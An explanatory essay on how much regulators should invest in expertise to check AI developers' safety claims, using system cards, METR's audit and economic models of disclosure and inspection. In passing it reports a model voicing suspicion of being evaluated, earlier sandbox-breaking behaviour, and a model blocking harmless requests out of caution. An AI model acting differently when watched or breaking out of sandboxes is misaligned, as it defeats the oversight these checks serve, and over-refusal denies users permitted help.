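# How much regulators should invest in the expertise to check AI developers' safety claims

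## What developers claim, what regulators decide, and where checking comes in

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities before release and publish their conclusions. A *safety claim* is a developer's statement that a model lacks a dangerous capability, or that its safeguards hold the risk to a stated level. Most of these claims appear in system cards, the technical documents that developers publish with new models. Governments in the UK, the US and the EU employ specialists who try to find out whether the claims are true. That work takes money, access and rare skills, and how much of it a government should pay for is an open question.

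Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are the same model, which Anthropic, a US company, offers to everyone as Fable and, with looser safeguards, to vetted users as Mythos. The company determined that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold". CB-2 is Anthropic's own label for a level of chemical and biological danger. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy a novel weapon, from start to finish, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise need.

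The evidence behind the claim is mixed. Anthropic asked specialists in biological and chemical defence to work through attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model level with a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. In another exercise, biologists paired with language-model experts had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists', and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. But Anthropic's reviewers repeatedly found that the model offered few novel ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, misreported findings from the literature, and wrote laboratory plans that ignored stated constraints. Anthropic judged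 these weaknesses disqualifying, but it admitted "some uncertainty" and kept the stricter biology safeguards it had put on the previous Mythos model.

So a regulator cannot accept the claim by looking up a number. It would have to know, at least:

- Where the line lies. Reviewing the card for the next model, Mythos 5.2, the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that it fell short of CB-2 but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold.
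- Whether the testers got the most out of the model. The specialists mostly used an earlier snapshot without the usual safety training, and Anthropic suspects that the disqualifying weaknesses are somewhat more pronounced in that variant than in the released model. That is awkward, because the weaknesses carry the argument.
- Whether the model behaves under test as it does elsewhere. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the 5.2 model voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.
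- Whether the tests measure the danger at all. Anthropic plans to retire one of them, on designing DNA that slips past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically.
- How the company chose its experts, and whether a panel on which one chemist gives 0 and two others see a knowledgeable colleague is large enough to settle anything.
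- How well the safeguards would hold if the claim turned out to be wrong.

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, so it is far better placed than any outsider to answer these questions. Other developers have the same advantage over outsiders. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the details about the technology and its risks have come primarily from the companies themselves.

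### Who does the asking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's main office for testing the most capable models. It has no regulatory powers and cannot compel developers to do anything, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with real influence on the parts of government that can.

The US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the Commerce Department. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* gives this as its current name. The unit was called CAISI until autumn 2026 and, before the change reported in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, the US AI Safety Institute. It tests models under voluntary agreements, and neither the AI companies nor the rest of the federal government is legally required to listen to it.

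The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models. The Act allows the Commission to demand information from a provider, conduct its own evaluation of a model and fine the provider.

Only the AI Office is a regulator in the strict sense. AISI and CAISI are *public evaluation bodies*, government units that test AI models whether or not they have the legal power to give orders. Other people use their findings to make decisions. All three bodies have difficulty knowing which of developers' safety claims to believe.

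### Reading, checking and testing

The cheapest thing a regulator can do with a claim is read it. A system card is a *disclosure*, information about a model that a developer gives to a regulator or the public, by choice or by law, and a skilled reader can learn a surprising amount from one. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic said it believed that using the model internally had not doubled the speed of its AI research. Doubling is the mark it uses for a separate risk threshold. The same card estimated the company's pace of progress at 1.88 times its earlier trend, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Thezvi noticed that 32 of 100 re-runs of the calculation came out at two or more, and argued that nobody with those figures could rule the threshold out. The argument has a gap, because the 1.88 estimate measures how fast capability scores rose for any reason, while Anthropic's claim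 concerns only the part due to AI. Still, by thezvi's account, Anthropic acknowledged a day after the release, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observation of current models.

A reader without any access had found the weak point, but he could not have determined from reading alone whether 1.88 was the right number.

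That requires somebody to check the developer's evidence. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, did this for the same question in 2026. It is an *outside evaluator*, a private or non-profit organisation, independent of the developer, that tests models or audits safety practices. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes how METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at close to twice the earlier rate, and that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the calculation from benchmark scores alone, which came to 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

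Access changed the answer in two ways. METR could include models the public had never seen, which is why its figure exceeds the 1.7 that Anthropic had published in an earlier system card. It could also discount informal polls in which employees had put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold, replies that METR treated as very weak evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' report next to Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold.

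The public, however, cannot repeat the exercise. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material, and METR reported that the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most useful. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but the redactions mean that readers now rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

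A regulator's remaining option is to produce its own evidence by running an *evaluation*, a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards work. AISI does this before major releases, and it tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 alongside METR and another outside group, Frontier Design. Evaluations can find problems that the developer missed. Transformer counted multiple vulnerabilities credited to AISI, and none to the American centre, in Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable and in OpenAI's for GPT-5.6.

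In practice, testing a model and checking its developer's claims overlap. In the passages that thezvi reproduces, METR's assessment of Mythos 5.2's research ability relies partly on what Anthropic reported about its own internal benchmarks. METR also examined an early version of the model, which was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The *detection rate* of a check is the probability that it finds a problem that exists. Its *verification cost* is the money, staff time, computing and delay needed to find out whether a claim is true.

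*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, sums up its advice as "trust but verify". It recommends that policy build on industry's expertise and also set up robust ways to verify safety claims independently. This is sensible, but it leaves open how much verifying to do.

### Two ways to be wrong

Someone has to decide whether a model is released, and they can make a mistake by allowing an unsafe model or by holding back a safe one.

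Releasing a dangerous model and holding back a safe one harm different people. If Anthropic's CB-2 claim were false and a group used the model to build a weapon, most of the victims would be people who had never used the model and had no say in its release. The developer would face lawsuits and damage to its reputation, but no company could compensate for a loss of that size. When a regulator holds back a safe model, the developer loses revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors, and its customers lose the use of the model. The delay can also reduce safety. A Mozilla engineer told Help Net Security that successive Claude models had helped harden Firefox, and that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the rate at which the team found vulnerabilities. If the model had been held back, attackers would have had more time to find the same bugs, and the people they harmed would not have known to blame the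 delay.

The US government made decisions of this kind in 2026. It used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable offline, later worked with the company to reopen access, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, CAISSI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the order, and its results had little influence on what happened. It is hard to say whether the order was a mistake, because nobody can observe what harm the model would have done if it had stayed online.

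The choice is rarely all or nothing, and both errors also occur on a smaller scale. Fable answers most requests but blocks high-risk ones in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic admitted that Fable 5.1 would block some harmless uses out of caution. In early testing of Fable 5.2, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks and said the safeguards were as robust as before. If that is right, many of the requests Fable 5.1 blocked were probably harmless.

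A stricter standard stops more unsafe models but also more safe ones, so a regulator that learns nothing new can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Learning more can reduce both kinds. Economists call spending to learn more *information acquisition*. They measure its benefit as the *value of information*, which is how much the expected loss falls when the regulator decides with the information instead of without it. A test has no value in this sense if its result could not change the decision, however good the science, so it matters a great deal what score would have crossed the threshold.

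### Expertise as a stock

An evaluation is a way to answer a question about one model. *Evaluation expertise* is the lasting stock of staff, methods and equipment that an organization uses to run evaluations and judge those of others. The two are quite different, but they are easy to confuse in a budget because both appear as spending on testing.

Expertise takes years to build. One of the tests behind the CB-2 claim is to design new RNA sequences with a desired property. Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 matched the top human performers depends on results that its partner, Dyno Therapeutics, had collected from 57 skilled people on the same task since 2018. A regulator that needed such a human baseline could not get one quickly.

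Expertise, once built, serves many decisions. On 22 September, three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 release, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 repeated the CB-2 claim, on the ground that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not overcome several of the same weaknesses. Anthropic made the claim again for Mythos 5.2 in November. An official who had worked through the Mythos 5.1 evidence properly would have started the next two cases with much of the work done, while one who had bought a single test report would have started from nothing.

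This expertise also goes out of date quickly. By September Anthropic had stopped running its older automated tests of AI research skill, because recent models had passed the highest human scores on many of them. It called a result on covert influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated, meaning that models score too near the top to be told apart. On the RNA task it had begun to report extra measures that separate recent models better than the old ones. A public body that bought an excellent set of tests in 2024 and then stopped spending would now have very little of use. Staff also move. In October 2026 CNA relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

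### When disclosure raises or lowers the value of expertise

How much of this stock is worth having depends on what developers already reveal, which can make it either less or more valuable. Someone buying a house faces a similar choice. If the seller hands over a recent damp survey from a firm the buyer trusts, paying for a second one makes less sense. The two surveys are *substitutes*, meaning that more of one makes the other less valuable. If the seller hands over the wiring diagrams, hiring an electrician makes more sense, because the electrician can learn in an hour what would otherwise require opening up the walls. The diagrams, in turn, are of no use to a buyer who can't read them and hires nobody. Diagrams and electrician are *complements*, because more of one makes the other more valuable.

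System cards contain some information that reduces the need for further testing and some that takes expertise to use. A credible result on a standard virology test lowers the value of running that test again, whereas the confidence interval around 1.88 was useful only to someone who knew what to do with it. So a law that forces developers to disclose more could be a reason to cut a testing budget or to raise it, depending on which kind of information they disclose.

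A regulator *under-invests* if it stops buying expertise before the point where one more unit is worth exactly what it costs, and *over-invests* if it buys past that point. The point depends on the models, the stakes, and what companies choose or are required to disclose. The question is then how much expertise a regulator should buy, given what developers disclose.

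## How a regulator's understanding of evidence affects what developers disclose

What developers disclose depends partly on who will read it. Good evidence takes work to produce, and a company gains little from that work if nobody at the regulator can tell good evidence from bad.

### Three models and a 9% limit

Suppose three developers each ask permission to release a model. The models carry a 1%, 5% and 20% risk of serious harm. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it. The regulator knows the three figures but not which developer each belongs to, and it permits release if the risk is no more than 9%.

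A regulator that cannot interpret the evidence can judge the three models only by their average risk, which is 26% divided by 3, or about 8.7%. That is under the regulator's limit for acceptable risk, so it permits all three, including one whose risk is more than twice the limit.

If the regulator instead has staff who can read the evidence, the developer of the 1% model proves its figure, because it wants lighter conditions or a faster decision than the others get. The other two models have an average risk of 12.5%, so the regulator would block both if their developers stayed silent. The developer of the 5% model was content to stay silent before, but now it must disclose to get its model released, so it does. The 20% model stays blocked whether or not its developer discloses. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

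Developers need a reason to start disclosing. If they want only permission and can get it without disclosing anything, the 1% developer gains nothing by proving its figure, and all three can stay silent and be assessed at 8.7%. A regulator can give them a reason by rewarding proof or by announcing that it will refuse any application without evidence.

The economist Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the general result that a salesman who can hide any of his data but cannot misreport them will conceal nothing that matters from a rational buyer. He suggested that the same kind of model could describe regulatory decisions. In his model, the buyer decides how many units to take, so every improvement in the buyer's opinion of the product benefits the salesman. The salesman therefore never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than the whole truth would,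 and the buyer's opinion is always at least as high as the truth justifies. But a rational buyer's opinions have to be right on average. Both can hold only if the buyer's opinion matches the truth every time, so the salesman cannot be hiding anything that would change it.

Milgrom noted that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument. According to Hotz and Xiao, the two economists started a line of thought that says worry about hidden product quality is misplaced because firms have strong reasons to reveal it voluntarily.

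In practice, sellers disclose less than the unravelling argument predicts. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and calls unravelling "frequently incomplete". For example, makers of healthier foods tended to label them voluntarily, while makers of less healthy ones often did not, and demand shifted when labels became compulsory. That shift suggests shoppers had not been treating a missing label as a sign of a less healthy product.

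### When silence is innocent

In the example, every developer that submitted no file was hiding something. Real developers may submit none because they never ran the test. Suppose that half of all developers have not run it, regardless of how risky their models are, and that those with good evidence disclose it. Models from the silent developers then have an average risk of 11.5%. The regulator still blocks these models, although two in three of the untested ones are within the limit.

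If nineteen in twenty developers have no evidence, the average risk among silent developers falls to about 8.9%. The regulator lets them through, so a developer that knows its model's risk is 20% can stay silent and get through with those that have no evidence.

Requiring developers to disclose whatever they know can discourage them from testing. In the model in Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2006), firms decide whether to pay to learn how risky their products are. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that says nothing must not have tested, so consumers think no worse of it, and it has less reason to test. Similarly, in the example of the three models, a developer that never tests is assigned the average of 8.7% and gets its permit, while one that tests has a one-in-three chance of finding 20% and losing it. So where the average model passes,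 regulators probably need to require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell found that mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same result if firms must compensate consumers for all harm, but this helps little when the harm could exceed what any company can pay.

Expertise helps a regulator get developers to disclose results, even before anyone has read them. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows, in a model, that firms set a lower bar for disclosing as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has any information. If an official knows that a developer runs a certain biology test on every model, the official can ask for this month's result, and the developer can no longer pretend that there isn't one.

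Disclosure also has downsides for developers. *An Empirical Assessment of Voluntary Disclosure Theory* tests a theory in which a firm discloses its performance only if that performance is good enough for the benefits to outweigh the downsides. If the 5% developer would spend more on proving its figure than it would earn from the release, it stays silent and the regulator blocks a model it would otherwise have permitted. For AI companies, a major downside is revealing secrets, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's report suggest. A regulator that knows exactly which figures it needs can ask for fewer.

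In Milgrom's model, a buyer can verify each fact a salesman reports and also the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom called this extreme and suggested, but did not explore, a more realistic model in which the buyer cannot check how many pieces of data the salesman has. AI regulators are much closer to that second buyer. The hardest claims they face are ones that nobody can prove, which the salesman never had to make. For example, no demonstration can establish that an AI model is unable to help anyone build a weapon. A developer can show at most that certain people tried and failed.

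### Knowing which omissions matter

If a developer's silence can be either innocent or damning, a regulator has to be able to tell which it is. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) argue in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a single interested party may be enough to bring out all the relevant information, provided that the decision-maker thinks strategically and is well informed about which variables matter and what the interested party wants.

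An official can be suspicious about a missing result only if they know that the test exists and that its result could change the decision. Suppose a developer reports how well a model answers written questions about virology but not whether it helps people do laboratory work. A virologist would notice the omission at once, but someone without that background could miss it because the reported science is high-quality. The developer's preferences are also not always obvious. A company may want its model to look harmless to regulators and powerful to investors, so an official has to know which audience a given number was meant for.

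A regulator can't make up for a lack of this knowledge by being suspicious of every omission. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much developers reveal about their models, reports that OpenAI once named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power but later disclosed nothing about its provider. Few people would conclude that OpenAI was now hiding something dangerous. A regulator that assumed the worst about every omission would waste time on gaps like this one, and developers would learn to overwhelm it with harmless detail.

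Milgrom and Roberts also considered whether competing interested parties could make up for a decision-maker's lack of knowledge. In general they cannot, but they can if their interests are sufficiently opposed. AI developers' interests seem only partly opposed. One developer might benefit from exposing a competitor's weak safety case, but all of them may prefer a lenient regulator. A developer also usually lacks access to its competitors' evidence.

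Even experts cannot detect some omissions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently establish which systems a company uses only internally, or what those systems can do. A regulator that doesn't know a model exists cannot infer anything from the company's silence about it.

A sceptical regulator needs some legal authority as well as skill, because its inference about silent developers is useless if it cannot act on it. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), the burden of proving non-compliance rests with the regulator, which gives providers considerable room to evade the rules. In the example, a regulator that had to prove a risk above 9% before blocking a developer could block neither silent developer, since 12.5% is only the average of their risks. The 5% developer would then have no reason to disclose.

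### What expertise adds to evidence, and evidence to expertise

So far we have assumed that either everyone at the regulator can read evidence or no one can, but in a real agency only some people can. Fishman and Hagerty (2003), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, studied a seller whose customers are mixed in this way. If too few customers understand a disclosure, the seller may not make it. Forcing the seller to disclose then benefits the customers who understand, makes no difference to the others, and harms the seller. Fishman and Hagerty concluded that mandatory disclosure should be expected in markets where product information is hard to understand, as information about AI safety surely is.

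The same logic gives a threshold for how many of a regulator's officials must be able to assess evidence. Suppose that preparing solid evidence costs the 5% developer a fifth of what its release is worth, and that the regulator assigns applications to officials at random. Officials who can assess evidence must refuse any application without solid evidence. The others can't tell solid evidence from padding, so they approve every application at 8.7%. Without solid evidence, the developer loses the release whenever it gets a skilled official, so the evidence is worth preparing only if more than one official in five is skilled.

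Under these assumptions, an agency that increases its skilled officials from one in twenty to three in twenty gets no extra disclosure, and might well conclude that the hiring was a waste. A fourth skilled official would bring it to the threshold, and a fifth would take it past. Costs vary among real developers, so the change would be more gradual, but an early trial with a tiny team could still badly understate what a larger team would achieve.

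The three models also show how much the two things are worth together. A limit of 9% implies that the regulator considers blocking a model about as bad as a 9% risk of harm. On that scale, permitting all three models gives an average loss of 8.7. Permitting the 1% and 5% models and blocking the other gives (1 + 5 + 9) / 3, which is 5. Evidence that nobody can read leaves the loss at 8.7, and so do skilled readers with nothing to read. Only the combination gets it down to 5. Expertise and disclosure are complements here in the strict sense, because each is worth nothing without the other. (In practice skilled staff can also test the models themselves, so they would be worth something even if developers disclosed nothing.)

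Disclosure also makes experts more valuable by showing them where to look. Suppose a safety claim rests on ten steps, one of which contains a mistake, and the staff have time to check two. If they choose at random, they have a one in five chance of finding the mistake. If the developer's account of its methods lets a specialist narrow the possibilities to four steps, the chance rises to one in two. For example, Anthropic acknowledged that the weaknesses behind its CB-2 claim may be more pronounced in the snapshot its specialists mostly tested. This gives a competent evaluator a good idea of which exercises to repeat on the released model.

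A developer's file can mislead experts, and a developer that knows what they like to read will polish those parts. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) quotes Smith, McKenzie and Jones, who describe a review limited to what the developer chooses to show as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". The paper recommends that reviewers ask for much more, including testing protocols, records of versions and configurations, and interviews with the developer's staff. Reviewers would need expertise to use this material.

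People can also decide poorly even when they have all the relevant information. Erlei and colleagues had participants choose whether to delegate a series of judgements to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Showing participants the systems' accuracy scores improved their choices, though less so when poor systems were common. But participants who could see everything relevant still delegated only about 58% of their judgements to systems that were right 90% of the time, and did about 20% worse than if they had delegated everything. These were consumers in an experiment, and trained officials may do better, but an official who understands the evidence and still distrusts it will block safe models.

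### Developers choose their tests

AI developers decide which tests to run and how hard to push the model in each, so they largely decide what evidence there is to disclose. The unravelling argument leaves this out because it takes the evidence as given.

Now suppose nobody knows which of the three models is which until someone tests them. A thorough test flags the 20% model nine times in ten, while a cursory one, with less time and less skilled testers, flags it one time in ten. Neither test flags the safer models. If a model passes the thorough test, its expected risk falls from 8.7% to 3.8%, but if it passes the cursory test, its expected risk only falls to 8.3%. A developer whose model passes either test can truthfully write that it tested the model and found no dangerous capability. An official who can't tell the tests apart will give that statement the same credit in both cases, so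 the developer has little reason to pay for the thorough test. An official who can tell them apart has good grounds to insist on the thorough test, even though 8.3% is under the limit.

Running a good test many times and reporting only the best result misleads a regulator in a similar way. Suppose a developer puts ten versions of the dangerous model through the thorough test, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of coming out clean. The chance that at least one does is about 65%. A regulator that sees one clean result, and doesn't know the developer may have tested nine other versions, will think the risk is 3.8% when it is about 7.2%.

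*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to report AI evaluations, asks developers whether they tested earlier versions without reporting it and whether the published results come from a model other than the released one. It also raises the possibility that developers could register tests in advance by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan, which keeps the plan private but lets them prove later what they had planned to run. This would partly satisfy the assumption Milgrom thought extreme, because an official could count the planned results that never appeared, though the official still wouldn't know whether the plan was any good.

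A developer need not be dishonest to withhold evidence. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision-maker but starts from a different opinion, which seems a fair description of a developer that sincerely believes its model is safe. The adviser works harder to gather evidence when their opinions are further apart, but reveals less of it. A sceptical regulator might therefore lead developers to test more but disclose a smaller share of the results.

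Regulators may do better to use developers' evidence than to ignore it and gather their own. Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016), in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, showed that decisions based on a biased expert's advice can be more precise than decisions based on information the decision-maker gathers directly, even if the expert is no more efficient at gathering it. The result doesn't establish how often this happens, but it supports paying for people who can judge a developer's tests as well as people who can repeat them.

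What developers disclose also depends on how much evidence the regulator can absorb. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data, and the salesman shows him the most favourable pieces. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes the rest are no better than the worst piece he has seen, but he learns less than he could have. A regulator with time to study only three of thirty tests should therefore choose the three itself.

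### Whether outsiders can do the reading

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, argue that disclosure rules tend to fail when agencies lack expertise. They concede that such rules are attractive because they are "forgiving of regulatory inexpertise". An agency can tell developers to hand over everything "relevant" or "material" without understanding how they build language models. But the agency still has to know what to ask for, and it needs auditors or whistleblowers to find out whether the answers are true. A vague demand also leaves room for "safetywashing", discussed in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), in which a company discloses information that looks reassuring but does little to improve safety.

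The US government required its agencies to list their own uses of AI, but at best half of those with demonstrable uses published a list. Customs and Border Protection refused to count its facial scanning as AI. An earlier attempt to compile such an inventory had taken some 30 Stanford students more than a year. In a second case, the Food and Drug Administration had let its random checks of food labels decline, and in 1994 Congress's audit office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would "depend largely on the food industry". The food-label case bears more directly on AI developers, since the AI inventory failed largely because officials disagreed about what counted as AI.

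One reply is that the agency needn't read the evidence itself. If developers publish it, academics, journalists and rivals can study it for free. Guha and colleagues offer some support for this. Securities analysts turn dense company filings into signals, such as share prices, that ordinary investors can use. In one study they cite, disclosure rules for hedge funds brought benefits without regulatory enforcement because the investors were sophisticated. But in another, the benefits of new accounting standards were concentrated in places that also stepped up enforcement. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Enforcement Affects Disclosure* (2022) likewise holds that the usefulness of disclosure rules depends largely on how well they are enforced. Enforcement is not the same as expertise, but these results fit the idea that disclosure works when a capable reader can act on what they find.

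AI has capable outside readers, and thezvi's reading of the Mythos 5.2 card suggests that they can be very good. But AI lacks most of the mechanisms that put pressure on a company when outsiders find a problem in its accounts. If an analyst finds one, clients can sell their shares, and shareholders can sue over a misstatement. A biologist who finds a problem in a system card can publish a blog post about it, but the people at risk may never have bought anything from the developer, so they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

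Outsiders also can't read what developers don't publish, and the most sensitive evidence is often the most important. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that independent experts receive information about risks and safeguards, but that only governments receive the details of how developers build and train their models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that redaction is common in nuclear and pharmaceutical audits and in current AI evaluations. These limits are reasonable, because publishing some details could help someone build a weapon. Outsiders can therefore replace some of a regulator's staff in reviewing published material, at no cost to the regulator, but confidential material needs readers whom the government employs or has cleared.

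Kolt and colleagues want outside experts to advise officials, particularly in fields where the government lacks enough expertise, but they also say a government needs technical competence, among other things, before it can use developers' reports at all. Officials have to judge the outside experts too. Thezvi's argument about the doubling threshold sounded decisive but had a gap, and a regulator that relied on him would have needed someone who could see both the argument's force and its gap.

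## How often to check claims, and how skill in checking deters false ones

Unlike Milgrom's salesman, who could only hide data, an AI developer can also misreport them. It might write that its testers tried hard to get dangerous help out of a model when they gave up after an afternoon. Nobody outside the company will know unless somebody pays to check, so a regulator has to decide which claims to check and how often.

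### Paying to find out

The standard economic model of this problem is *costly state verification*, from Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). Two people share a risk. One has an income that varies, and the other can learn what it was only through a costly audit. They agree beforehand when to audit and who will pay what. Without an audit, the payment cannot depend on the income, because the person who knows it would report whichever figure led to the lowest payment. So the best agreement has a fixed payment and no audit in good years, and an audit when that person reports a bad year and asks to pay less. Townsend noted that this resembles a bond, whose holders investigate only if the firm defaults.

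Applied to AI, the model suggests that regulators should check claims that would get a developer lighter treatment, such as a claim that its AI system is below a threshold. A developer that declares its system dangerous and accepts the strictest safeguards has little to gain from a false declaration, so the regulator can usually take its word.

A regulator need not check every claim. If every report triggers an audit, lying is clearly worse than telling the truth, so the auditor can skip a few audits without making lies worthwhile. Townsend used an example with two possible incomes to show that random audits can therefore work better than audits that always follow a given report, and he called this a major criticism of his own simpler scheme. In *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, Mookherjee and Png (1989) found that in very general circumstances a tax authority should audit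 some reports at random and reward the taxpayers it finds to be truthful. An AI regulator could similarly give a faster decision to a developer whose claim has survived a check.

Townsend assumed that an audit reveals the truth without error. No check of an AI model does that, which is where skill comes in.

### The minimum useful skill

Suppose a developer gains g by overstating how safe its model is. The regulator checks a share q of claims, and a check exposes a false one with probability s, the detection rate. A developer that gets caught pays F, which covers the fine and any other cost of exposure. Overstating then brings in g and costs q·s·F on average, while honesty brings in nothing and costs nothing. So the developer stays honest when

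q·s·F ≥ g.

Suppose a developer gains 30 from a false claim (g) and faces a penalty of 100 if caught (F). To deter false claims, the share of claims checked (q) multiplied by the detection rate (s) must then reach 0.3. A regulator that detects 50% of the false claims it checks must check 60% of all claims, while one that detects 80% needs to check only 37.5%. The more skilled team costs less overall as long as each of its checks costs less than 1.6 times as much.

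But if the detection rate is below 0.3, even checking every claim won't deter false ones. A regulator that checks every claim but catches only a fifth of the false ones imposes an expected penalty of 20 on a lie worth 30. Greater skill allows less frequent checks only when the detection rate is above this minimum, which is g/F. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same kind of threshold for arms-control treaties, where a state complies only if its chance of escaping detection is low enough.

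Repeating a check helps a regulator catch defects it missed by chance, but doesn't make up for a lack of skill. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a defect in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given defect is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three annual audits. That calculation assumes the audits are independent, but an evaluator who doesn't know how to get a capability out of a model will miss it in the second year for the same reason as in the first.

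The detection rate also depends on more than skill. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models it as the product of the chance that an auditor catches a fault, the chance that the auditor reports it, and whether the auditor has the evidence. The paper assumes values for these rather than taking them from real audits. Under those values, an auditor appointed by a regulator catches and reports an average of 93% of faults across four kinds. If the same auditor sees only the provider's own logs, the average falls to 46.5% because the rate for two of the kinds drops to zero. Deterrence depends on the detection rate for the kind of false claim a developer would actually make. The 46.5% average is above the minimum of 0.3, but a developer that knows which faults the logs don't show faces no deterrent against false claims about them.

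### When the regulator cannot promise to check

All of this assumes that the regulator checks as often as it announced. But if the threat of checks makes every developer honest, every check costs money and finds nothing. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) notes that a regulator that expects truthful reports has no incentive to pay for checking them afterwards. Developers can anticipate this, so they may doubt that the checks will happen.

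Economists and arms-control analysts study this situation as an *inspection game*, in which the inspector and the inspected each choose with the other in mind. Let a check cost c and let a detection be worth B to the regulator. If a share x of claims is false, a check is worth x·s·B on average. When that exceeds c, the regulator wants to check everything, so developers stop overstating. When it is less than c, the regulator wants to check nothing, so they start again. The only stable point is where a check just pays for itself, at

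x = c/(s·B).

With c = 2 and B = 50, 8% of claims are false if the detection rate is 0.5, and 5% if it is 0.8. Developers must also be indifferent between lying and being honest, because otherwise they would all do the same thing. This indifference again sets the frequency of checks at g/(s·F).

| Detection rate | Share of claims checked | False claims if the regulator can commit | False claims if it cannot |
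|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100%, without effect | 100% | 100% |
| 0.35 | 86% | 0% | 11.4% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 0% | 5% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 4% |

Most of the benefit comes from getting past the minimum, and each further increase in skill helps less. The table assumes that a skilled check costs no more than an unskilled one. If the check with a detection rate of 0.8 cost 3.2 instead of 2, the rate of false claims would be back at 8%.

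If a regulator's chance of detecting a false claim when it checks one rises from 0.5 to 0.8, it makes about 38 checks per 100 claims instead of 60, and exposes 1.5 false claims instead of 2.4. Undetected false claims also fall, from 5.6 to 3.5, but nobody can observe those. A treasury that judged its evaluators by how many false claims they caught would therefore conclude that the spending on expertise had made them worse.

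The difference between the last two columns is the value of commitment. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows this value in a related model. An inspector who commits to a random schedule can use the same schedule as one who doesn't, but commitment makes the inspected party obey the rules as long as inspections remain.

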